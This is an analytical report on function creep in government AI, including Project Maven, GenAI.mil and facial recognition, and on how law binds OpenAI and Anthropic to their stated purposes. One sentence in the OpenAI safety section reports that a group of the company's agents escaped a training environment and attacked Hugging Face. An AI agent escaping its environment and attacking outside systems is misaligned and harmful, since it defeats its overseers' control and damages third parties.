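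Military research can also be used in ways its funders didn't plan. DARPA held races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005, when Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The armed forces fell far short of that target, but Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won the second race, went on to start Google's self-driving car project. People don't take this as evidence that DARPA secretly wanted to develop driverless taxis.

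So when a grant was for basic research, a later use is very weak evidence about whether the funder was honest. But if nobody can foresee that the research will be used for surveillance, funders can't claim to foresee cures either, and an agency that takes credit for unexpected benefits should accept some responsibility for unexpected harms. Funders would be more candid if they justified such grants by the knowledge they are likely to produce, which is what most NSF staff seem to care about anyway.

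The argument also gets weaker as the number of grants grows. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down this year without knowing which ones. After thirty years of patents, an agency with a large programme on tracking people in video can likewise expect some of the results to be used for surveillance, and it could say so when it asks for the money. The argument hardly applies to a project like iBorderCtrl, where border guards helped to design the system.

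A federal agency could check, without great expense, whether the AI research it funds is used as it said it would be. American inventors already have to name the agency in a patent if its grant led to the invention, and the agency could use Kalluri and colleagues' method to find patents that only cite research it paid for. It still wouldn't know which inventions anyone had built, but it would learn more than it can from a report researchers write in the month their grant ends.

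## Do governments use AI systems only for the purposes they announced?

Governments often use AI for more than they first announced, but they tend to update the stated purpose in a later memo, budget request or law. The clearest example is Project Maven, which the US military started in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video and now uses to find targets and order strikes on them.

### Project Maven, from drone video to air strikes

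Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, created Project Maven in a Department of Defense memo of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Its first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. Work expected this to "reduce the human factors burden" on analysts, produce more usable intelligence and improve military decisions. Later that year, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, said he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

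Maven's stated purpose was broader than sparing analysts. Work wrote that the team's objective was to turn the department's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed", and that successful tools should spread to other areas of defence intelligence. Anyone reading the memo in 2017 would have expected Maven to move beyond drone video, and probably to help with targeting, since that is one of the main uses armies have for intelligence. They would have had less reason to expect a system for ordering the strike itself.

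That system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built after Google left the project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that finds possible targets in live satellite or drone video and puts a yellow box around them. In the same program, an officer can select a target, compare the available means of attack by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

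Maven seems to have saved labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that drew on more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, and much else had improved in 20 years, but even a small part of that saving would have met Cukor's goal. The military then used the time it saved to attack more targets. It struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Neither official figure shows how much Maven contributed to each strike, or how many of the targets the software identified correctly.

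Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026), Aaj TV's reprint of a Reuters report. If so, Cukor's assurance is still literally true. But the officer now chooses from a software-generated list, and people outside the military don't know how long each choice takes. They can't calculate this from the strike rate, because many officers work at once.

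| Date | Money | Users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Contract worth up to $480 million over five years | Thousands planned, at five commands |
| May 2025 | Contract ceiling raised to nearly $1.3 billion | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | More than $240 million planned for the fiscal year | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | More than $2 billion requested for the next fiscal year | More than 100,000 |

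Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) reports the plan for five commands. The annual sums are for a budget line that also pays for other software, but over $1.5 billion of the latest request is for wider access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). Officials justified the increase by citing the "decision advantage across all domains" that Maven offers commanders and its promotion to a program of record, which is about the most permanent status a Pentagon program can have. They did not cite the need to relieve tired analysts, as they had in 2017. The Pentagon had rewritten the purpose to match the use, as EU legislators had done with the Eurodac fingerprint database.

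Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the promotion in a memo of 9 March 2026, when Maven was already in use at every regional command. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that Maven had grown so fast because it had "very little structure", and would not have done so as a program of record. This may have been good management, but the formal decision about what Maven is for came after most of its growth. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who complained of "a lack of transparency" and wanted to know whether Maven would remain a way of sharing information and suggesting targets for people to review, or become the system through which commanders direct a war. The Pentagon declined to discuss the handover of the programme, citing operational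 security, while the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was posting videos of strikes online.

Maven only partly fits Koops's definition of function creep, in which people fail to acknowledge a change and so never debate it properly. Google's employees debated Maven loudly in 2018, and officials now boast about the result. Fewer people noticed Maven's move from intelligence to command, which happened as engineers added one function after another.

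Maven is still spreading. Stanley said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and Poland signed a contract for it in November (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The Pentagon has also ordered its agencies to find uses for Palantir's software, which includes Maven, although an agency normally has a purpose first and then looks for a product. The memo containing that order covers up to $244 million of work without competition and gives none of the justifications that such contracts require (Wakeman 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*).

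### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial chatbots, in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) says the site was meant to help service members, civilian employees and contractors with "back-office functions and other tasks". Google's Gemini was the first chatbot on the site. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join, and wrote in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that AI could "help protect people, deter adversaries, and prevent future conflict". After months of security testing, ChatGPT became available for unclassified work on 31 August, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

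The service exists and a great many people have tried it, though officials disagree about how many.

- In June there were 1.5 million daily users, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.
- On 22 September James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day.
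- That same week the Pentagon's top AI officer claimed more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

These figures can't all be right, since a service can't have more users in a single week than it has had in total. Mazol's account is the most believable because he separated people who had used the service from people who rely on it. By his count, 57 per cent of the workforce had used GenAI.mil and about 17 per cent used it heavily.

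It is harder to establish what staff use GenAI.mil for, because no one has published a breakdown of its conversations like those that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own customers. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported that staff had built 100,000 agents by April and that officials described using the service to write reports to Congress. This is back-office work, but Congress relies on such reports to supervise the Pentagon and may want to know who checked them. Officials presented the new chatbots as meeting "warfighter needs", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Most use of GenAI.mil may be less military than that description suggests, the reverse of Maven, whose first justification sounded more clerical than its later use.

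This could change when the Pentagon puts the models on its secret and top-secret networks, as Mazol said it would. Intelligence officers and war planners use those networks, and the phrase "other tasks" is broad enough to cover whatever they ask the models to do.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Department of Energy is to build a platform that combines its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents, so that researchers can train models on the data and automate experiments. The Department of Energy (2025) promised that the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

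Doubling in ten years means growing about 7 per cent a year, but neither the order nor the promise defines what to count. The result would differ depending on whether one counted papers, patents or new drugs, and "impact" could mean many things. The order's deadlines are much easier to check.

| Due | What the Secretary of Energy had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
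| 22 February | Identify the available computing resources |
| 24 March | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July | Review laboratories where robots can run experiments |
| 21 August | "Seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November | Report to the president on users, results and partnerships |

In preparation, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, mostly technology companies, in December 2025 and published 26 challenges in February 2026. The August demonstration matters more, but it depended on funding, and the order required the Secretary only to try to hold it. The November report should cover "measurable scientific advances", the record needed for a fair comparison. The Secretary must send it to the president, but the order does not require anyone to publish it. Even a good first report could provide little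 evidence about a ten-year goal.

Some military uses of the platform are consistent with its announced purposes. The order names it the American Science and Security Platform and lists national security among its aims. The department's laboratories also design nuclear weapons, so officials who called Genesis a science project were describing only part of it.

### What agencies must list

US civilian agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses under a 2020 executive order and a 2022 law, which gives the public a better record than speeches. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish one, and other agencies can leave out national security systems. The public therefore has to piece together the uses of Maven from budget papers and conference remarks.

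The government-wide inventory for 2024 listed 2,133 uses of AI, and agencies classed 351 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. In April 2025 the White House budget office merged the rights and safety labels into one, "high-impact", for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies that use high-impact AI must test it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. But agencies decide for themselves which uses get the label, and they can argue that an officer made the decision and the software only advised. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined.

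Inventory entries on immigration enforcement can leave out a lot. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, lists more than 200 uses of AI, including Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection both listed the app as deployed and high-impact, and named the Japanese company NEC as the supplier. WIRED noted that ICE had not finished assessing the app's effects, though its officers had been using it since May 2025. ICE may not have broken the new rules, because agencies had until April 2026 to meet them, but agencies are meant to complete the assessment before people use the system.

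404 Media revealed the app seven months before the inventory came out, and its reporting includes details missing from the inventory. It found that officers point the app at people in the street, and that the app relies on a system the border agency uses to check travellers entering and leaving the country. According to an internal document for officers, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. In one case, an ICE officer scanned the same woman twice and got two different wrong names.

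The inventory accurately gives the app's purpose as identifying people, which is what officers use it for. But travellers posed for the pictures at airport desks in order to cross a border, and those pictures now help officers decide whether someone on a pavement in Chicago is in the country legally. An inventory that lists each app separately, with its present purpose, will not show that kind of function creep.

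### Two institutes with new names

A government can also change the stated purpose of an organisation that tests AI. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study misuse, effects on society, and the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and child abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

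The institute's work changed less than that suggests. The tests it published in 2024 were already mostly about chemistry, biology, hacking and how easily users could get round a model's safeguards. After the change it continued to study loss of control and how chatbots persuade people, and in July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for alignment research, which few people would consider security work. The clearest loss was its work on bias, though it had published little on the subject.

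The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre kept testing models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also took on more commercial and political work. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, on security, price and how closely their answers matched the Chinese government's views. DeepSeek's models did worse on nearly every measure. The security findings may well be sound, but the centre was now responsible for promoting American AI abroad, which gave it an interest in the result.

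As with Maven, officials began to change the institute's work before they formally revised its purpose. In March 2025, three months before the institute's new name was announced, WIRED reported that its parent agency had told outside partners to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and to put more weight on reducing "ideological bias".

### When a court holds a government to its purpose

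The EU restricts this sort of drift through purpose limitation, a rule that new uses of personal data must be compatible with the original purpose. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation sets out the rule and also requires the original purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". To judge whether a new use is compatible, an organisation considers how closely it is linked to the original purpose, how sensitive the data are, what people would have expected when they gave the data, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards exist. Scientific research and statistics normally count as compatible, and legislators can authorise other new uses for reasons such as public security. The police are covered by a separate law with a similar principle, and national security is outside EU data protection law.

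Germany's Constitutional Court applied its own version of the principle to police use of Palantir's software in February 2023. Police in the state of Hesse had been using Hessendata, a program built on that software, to search across their databases. Politicians had introduced it mainly to fight terrorism, but the state's law allowed the police to use it to prevent a wide range of crimes. The judges held that combining data from separate investigations produces new knowledge about people, including witnesses and victims who are in the files by chance, so the police need a better reason to combine the data than they had to collect each item. They struck down a similar law in Hamburg and gave Hesse until the end of September to narrow its own. Hesse did so and continued to use the software.

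The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link tax, benefit, housing and other records and pick out people who might be committing fraud. It used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, kept the risk model secret and did not tell the people the system flagged. In 2019, the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that SyRI had yet to uncover a single case of fraud. The following year, the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because no one could check whether the intrusion was justified. The government dropped the system and did not appeal.

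Unlike the police in Hesse, the Dutch officials had kept to their announced purpose of catching fraud. They lost because a legitimate purpose doesn't excuse a system that nobody can inspect. Both courts also knew what the system was for, an advantage they wouldn't have with a chatbot. SyRI could only produce lists of suspects.

General-purpose models are hard to reconcile with purpose limitation from the moment data is collected. Someone who described an illness on a public forum in 2015 wanted advice from other patients. A developer who copies the post to train a language model has a different purpose, and often can't name the eventual uses because its customers will think of most of them. Regulators have tried to make the rule workable. The British data protection authority said in 2024 that developing a model and building an application on it are separate purposes, and that an organisation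 has to justify each. The French authority lets developers state their purpose by describing the type of model and its foreseeable abilities. That works well for a translation program, but a model that can write, code and analyse photographs has so many foreseeable abilities that listing them would exclude almost nothing.

Most of the burden then falls on the organisation that uses the model. A ministry can declare that its staff will use a chatbot to draft letters, and purpose limitation will apply to any personal data they type in. But staff who use the chatbot to draft a letter to an asylum seeker can also ask it, with the same file open, whether she is telling the truth. The ministry can forbid this in its staff rules, but someone would have to read the logs to check whether staff obey.

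## Can the law hold an AI company to its stated purpose?

The courts that ruled on Hessendata and SyRI were enforcing rights that people hold against the state. Nobody has a comparable right to make an AI company benefit humanity, so the company's purpose binds it only if a law lets someone enforce it. In the United States, attorneys general can use charity law, shareholders can use the law on public benefit corporations, and regulators, customers and investors can act against misleading claims. Anthropic has also set up a trust that chooses most of its directors.

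### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. If they don't, the people it was supposed to help usually can't sue, so enforcement falls to the state attorney general. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. To win in court, either would have to show that the directors had diverted charitable assets or neglected their duties.

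Both attorneys general had reason to look closely at OpenAI after December 2024, when it proposed to end its nonprofit's control of its for-profit arm. The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange and spent the money on separate charitable projects, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). The following April, AI researchers, legal scholars and at least three Nobel laureates signed an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, urging the two attorneys general to block the plan. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Later that month, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a letter that it was, and would remain, "fully compliant with its legal obligations".

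In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring. The agreement settled Bonta's investigation, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), so he never had to prove anything in court. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel statement from Delaware contain the main terms.

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them.
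- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the corporation's board.
- The Foundation's directors must report to the attorneys general twice a year, and the corporation's senior staff four times a year.

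The attorneys general also get 21 days' notice before anyone restricts the Foundation's control, and they reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that OpenAI must warn the state of other significant changes in its governance.

Oversight by state attorneys general has so far changed an AI company's plans more than any other legal tool. OpenAI had wanted to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but instead had to agree with two states to keep it. However, the attorneys general had help from a public campaign, and formal control may have little practical effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly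 imposed its values on the business. The exception is the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which was reversed in less than a week.

In October 2026, critics of the deal published *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment of its first year. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for the nonprofit's control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second director without a seat there when he joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics complain that this was the bare minimum, but OpenAI did comply. Their objection to the other nine is stronger, because those directors have to supervise decisions they made themselves as members of the corporation's board.

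*OpenAI Report Card* also lists deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have a financial interest. The largest is a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. OpenAI signed it about two months after the agreement with California. Such deals can be legal if directors without a stake approve them with full knowledge of the conflict, but OpenAI's board has few members without links to the corporation who could review them.

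OpenAI has made some effort to separate the two boards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and that Christiano attends the corporation's meetings as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. She also said it was "really hard to know" how well OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much.

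Safety is a harder test of the agreement, which requires the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and resources. The critics doubt that it has, and point out that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general is investigating. OpenAI responded by asking Governor Gavin Newsom for stricter state rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The request is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the committee had the means to do its job. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release.

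### Musk's lawsuit

Donors usually have even less power over a charity than its attorney general does, because a gift belongs to the charity once given. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, arguing that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman had breached it by building a for-profit business. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them.

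The three-week trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that OpenAI was like a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI said that Musk had wanted control of the company, left when he didn't get it, and sued only after founding a competitor. Musk's lawyers also questioned Brockman about an early journal entry that said it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit without Musk.

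The jurors never had to decide between these accounts. They took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so the question was whether he could have brought it before August 2021. OpenAI argued that he could have, since he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

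OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said afterwards that the jury had rejected Musk's stories and that OpenAI was "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". The verdict doesn't support that description, because the jury stopped at the first question on its form. For the same reason, the jury didn't test Molo's statement that the evidence of a breach was "quite strong". Molo plans to appeal. If Musk had won, the judge would have had to decide on a remedy. Musk's expert had begun to testify that $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

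The case shows why donors find gradual mission drift hard to challenge. In 2019 a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI and investors' returns were capped, so a donor who sued then might well have lost because there was no clear breach. By the time the breach looked clear to Musk, the jury thought he had waited too long. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a case, which makes it much easier to challenge a gradual change.

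### Who can sue a public benefit corporation?

Directors of an ordinary company generally have to serve its shareholders. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the same duty. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

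Only shareholders can sue over this balance. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a company worth *V* dollars, the minimum holding is therefore

- 0.02 × *V* before listing
- the smaller of 0.02 × *V* and $2 million after listing.

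While a company worth $500 billion is unlisted, the people suing must own $10 billion of its shares. Once it lists, they need only $2 million. The $2 million threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the high threshold of 2 per cent still applies. Musk's side described OpenAI's business as worth $800 billion, which would make a 2 per cent stake worth $16 billion. Very few shareholders own that much, and those that do, such as Microsoft, have the most to gain from profits.

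Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded. On 20 November 2026, the company announced the closing of its offering, in which investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026), so a 2 per cent stake would be worth $26 billion. But 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million at the offer price, are now enough to bring a case, so a pension fund or a small group of wealthy critics could do so.

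Shareholders who sued to make a public benefit corporation put its purpose first would probably lose. Delaware law protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed, had no personal stake in it, and didn't decide in a way that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that discussed the risks of a new model for an afternoon and then released it would almost certainly meet that standard. The safety clause in OpenAI's settlement is stricter, because it forbids directors to weigh shareholders' profits at all, but an attorney general is most likely to enforce it. Shareholders have not won such a suit in any well-known case.

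The law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company chooses its own measures of success and doesn't need an outside audit.

A company can also give up its benefit status. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed approval from only a majority of its voting shares to do this, unless its charter requires more. xAI, a Nevada company, dropped its benefit status in 2024, and nobody outside the company had a say in the decision.

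### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders wanted something stronger than benefit status, so the company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company, choose most of its directors. When the founders prepared to take Anthropic public, they also gave themselves a majority of the general shareholder vote.

| Group | What it can do | What it can't do alone |
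|---|---|---|
| Trustees (one Class T share) | Elect and remove three of seven directors, and nominate a fourth | Fill or empty the fourth seat, or manage the company |
| Seven co-founders (one Class F share) | Cast 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors | Remove the trust's directors |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | Share the other 49.9% | Outvote the founders |
| Employees (Class E) | Vote on certain limited matters | Vote on anything else |
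| Partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Share in profits | Vote, except where the law requires it |

Founders often keep control of their companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's trust is more unusual, and its board majority is less secure than it first appears.

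The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, normally requires independent directors on that committee, but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. It has used the exemption to give its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. She therefore has a say in whether the trust can appoint or remove the seventh director.

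Suppose executives want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can't forbid the release. They can replace their own three directors with people who will object. But if the founders' three directors support the release, the seventh director decides, and the trustees can't replace that director without the committee's consent.

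If the founders want to hold back a profitable model and investors object, the founders win. They can outvote every other shareholder on a general resolution, and the trust has no reason to side with the investors. But if no majority of the founders agrees on how to cast the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shares, so the public shareholders could end up deciding. On the whole, the structure protects Anthropic's mission from investors much better than from its founders.

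Employees' Class E shares carry no claim on profits and only a few voting rights. But the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Many of them also own ordinary shares or hope to, which gives them the financial interest that trustees are supposed to lack. They may also care more about safety than most shareholders do, since many joined Anthropic for that reason, but the trust is meant to work even if that changes.

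Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate Anthropic's trust. In a Harvard paper described by Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's for this reason. Such an override limits the damage that an unaccountable board can do to investors, but it also weakens directors who want to put safety first, as Governance Intelligence notes. Fried and Reiter had good reason to see a trade-off, because trustees who choose their own successors can make mistakes too.

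The trust has been slow to use its power. In early October, the pseudonymous loops counted three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one vacant seat that belonged to the trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken a tied vote, but the trustees could have gained a majority of the board by filling the seat. According to loops, the agreement that governs the trust was not public, so outsiders couldn't check what else might limit the trust's power.

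The trustees are well-known people from outside the AI industry. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That fits the trustees' careers, but three of the four have made or advised on decisions with major public consequences, and that experience may be as useful to a trustee as technical knowledge.

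Neither company has settled who can stop a release. OpenAI's committee has written authority to do so, but most directors on the board it belongs to also serve the corporation. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, but Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such a decision to the board. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

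The balance will change when the founders leave. Their Class F share disappears after fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the company that holds it for 90 days in a row. The trust would then be the most powerful body at Anthropic. The board's seats would come up for election in three groups over three years, so an investor who bought many shares couldn't quickly replace the other directors.

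### Misleading customers and investors

Laws against deception can punish a company for misleading customers about its public purpose, though they don't require it to have one. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision, but not that the company meant to deceive them. Only the commission can enforce the federal law, but most states have similar laws, and many allow customers to sue.

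The commission has won cases over specific claims about AI. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. A promise to benefit humanity would be much harder to challenge. No customer could show what the promise led them to expect, and courts tend to treat such language as puffery, meaning praise so vague that nobody should rely on it.

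Statements about safety and privacy fall in between. On 14 October 2026 the commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The demands are part of an investigation into whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. If a company said it ran a particular test before every release, the commission could check whether it did.

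California has made some of these promises mandatory. A 2025 state law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Of the available laws, this one comes closest to making a company do what it says, but the company writes the plan itself and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. The penalty is also small for a company like OpenAI, which takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

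Securities law lets investors sue if a company misleads them about something important and they lose money as a result. They usually have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Buyers in a public offering don't have to prove this about errors in the prospectus, so Anthropic now has a strong reason to be careful. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

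Investors have had less success suing over statements of principle. Goldman Sachs told its shareholders that "our clients' interests always come first", and some sued after the bank admitted that it had given clients incomplete information about an investment. In 2023, after more than ten years of litigation, a federal appeals court ruled that they couldn't proceed as a class, largely because the statements were too generic. Ortutay recalls that the motto "Don't Be Evil", which Google featured prominently in its 2004 prospectus, was not legally binding.

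Anthropic has reduced its legal exposure by telling investors on the first page of its prospectus that it must balance their interests against those of others. An investor who loses money because Anthropic delays a model will find it hard to claim surprise. Investors have no claim when a company makes money by abandoning its purpose, because they haven't lost anything. Securities law therefore helps most when a broken promise becomes a scandal and the share price falls.

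Publicity may be more useful than lawsuits. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Anthropic will publish much more as a listed company, partly because the law requires it and partly to win investors' trust. OpenAI is already getting more attention as it moves towards its own listing. Ten state attorneys general have asked the securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings, and a committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation. A listing could also affect the 2025 settlement. Fortune quotes a prediction that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure lowers the price that investors will pay.

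### Do the different structures lead to different decisions?

Google is an ordinary for-profit company, OpenAI is a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares the three to see whether legal structure affects what AI companies do. She concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest.

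Lévesque attributes this to the cost of AI. Each company must keep raising money to train and run its models, and investors can ask for changes before they invest. OpenAI fits this account well. It said it needed more capital both when it added a for-profit arm and when it later dropped the cap on returns. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 despite $33.2 billion in revenue, according to a filing that Lévesque cites.

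The word "any" is too strong. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business by keeping its limits on military use, and Google gave up Project Maven despite the revenue it expected. Both companies might have hoped to gain in other ways, by keeping staff or pleasing customers, but their decisions clearly went against their immediate financial interest.

These cases better support a narrower version of her argument, that legal structure makes little difference. Google had no public benefit purpose or trust when it left Maven, and its protesting employees had no special legal rights. There is no public sign that Anthropic's trustees or charter forced Amodei to refuse the Pentagon. An ordinary company could probably have refused too, because American courts rarely second-guess a board's choice of customers. A comparison of three companies also can't separate the effect of their legal structures from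 that of their founders, products and customers.

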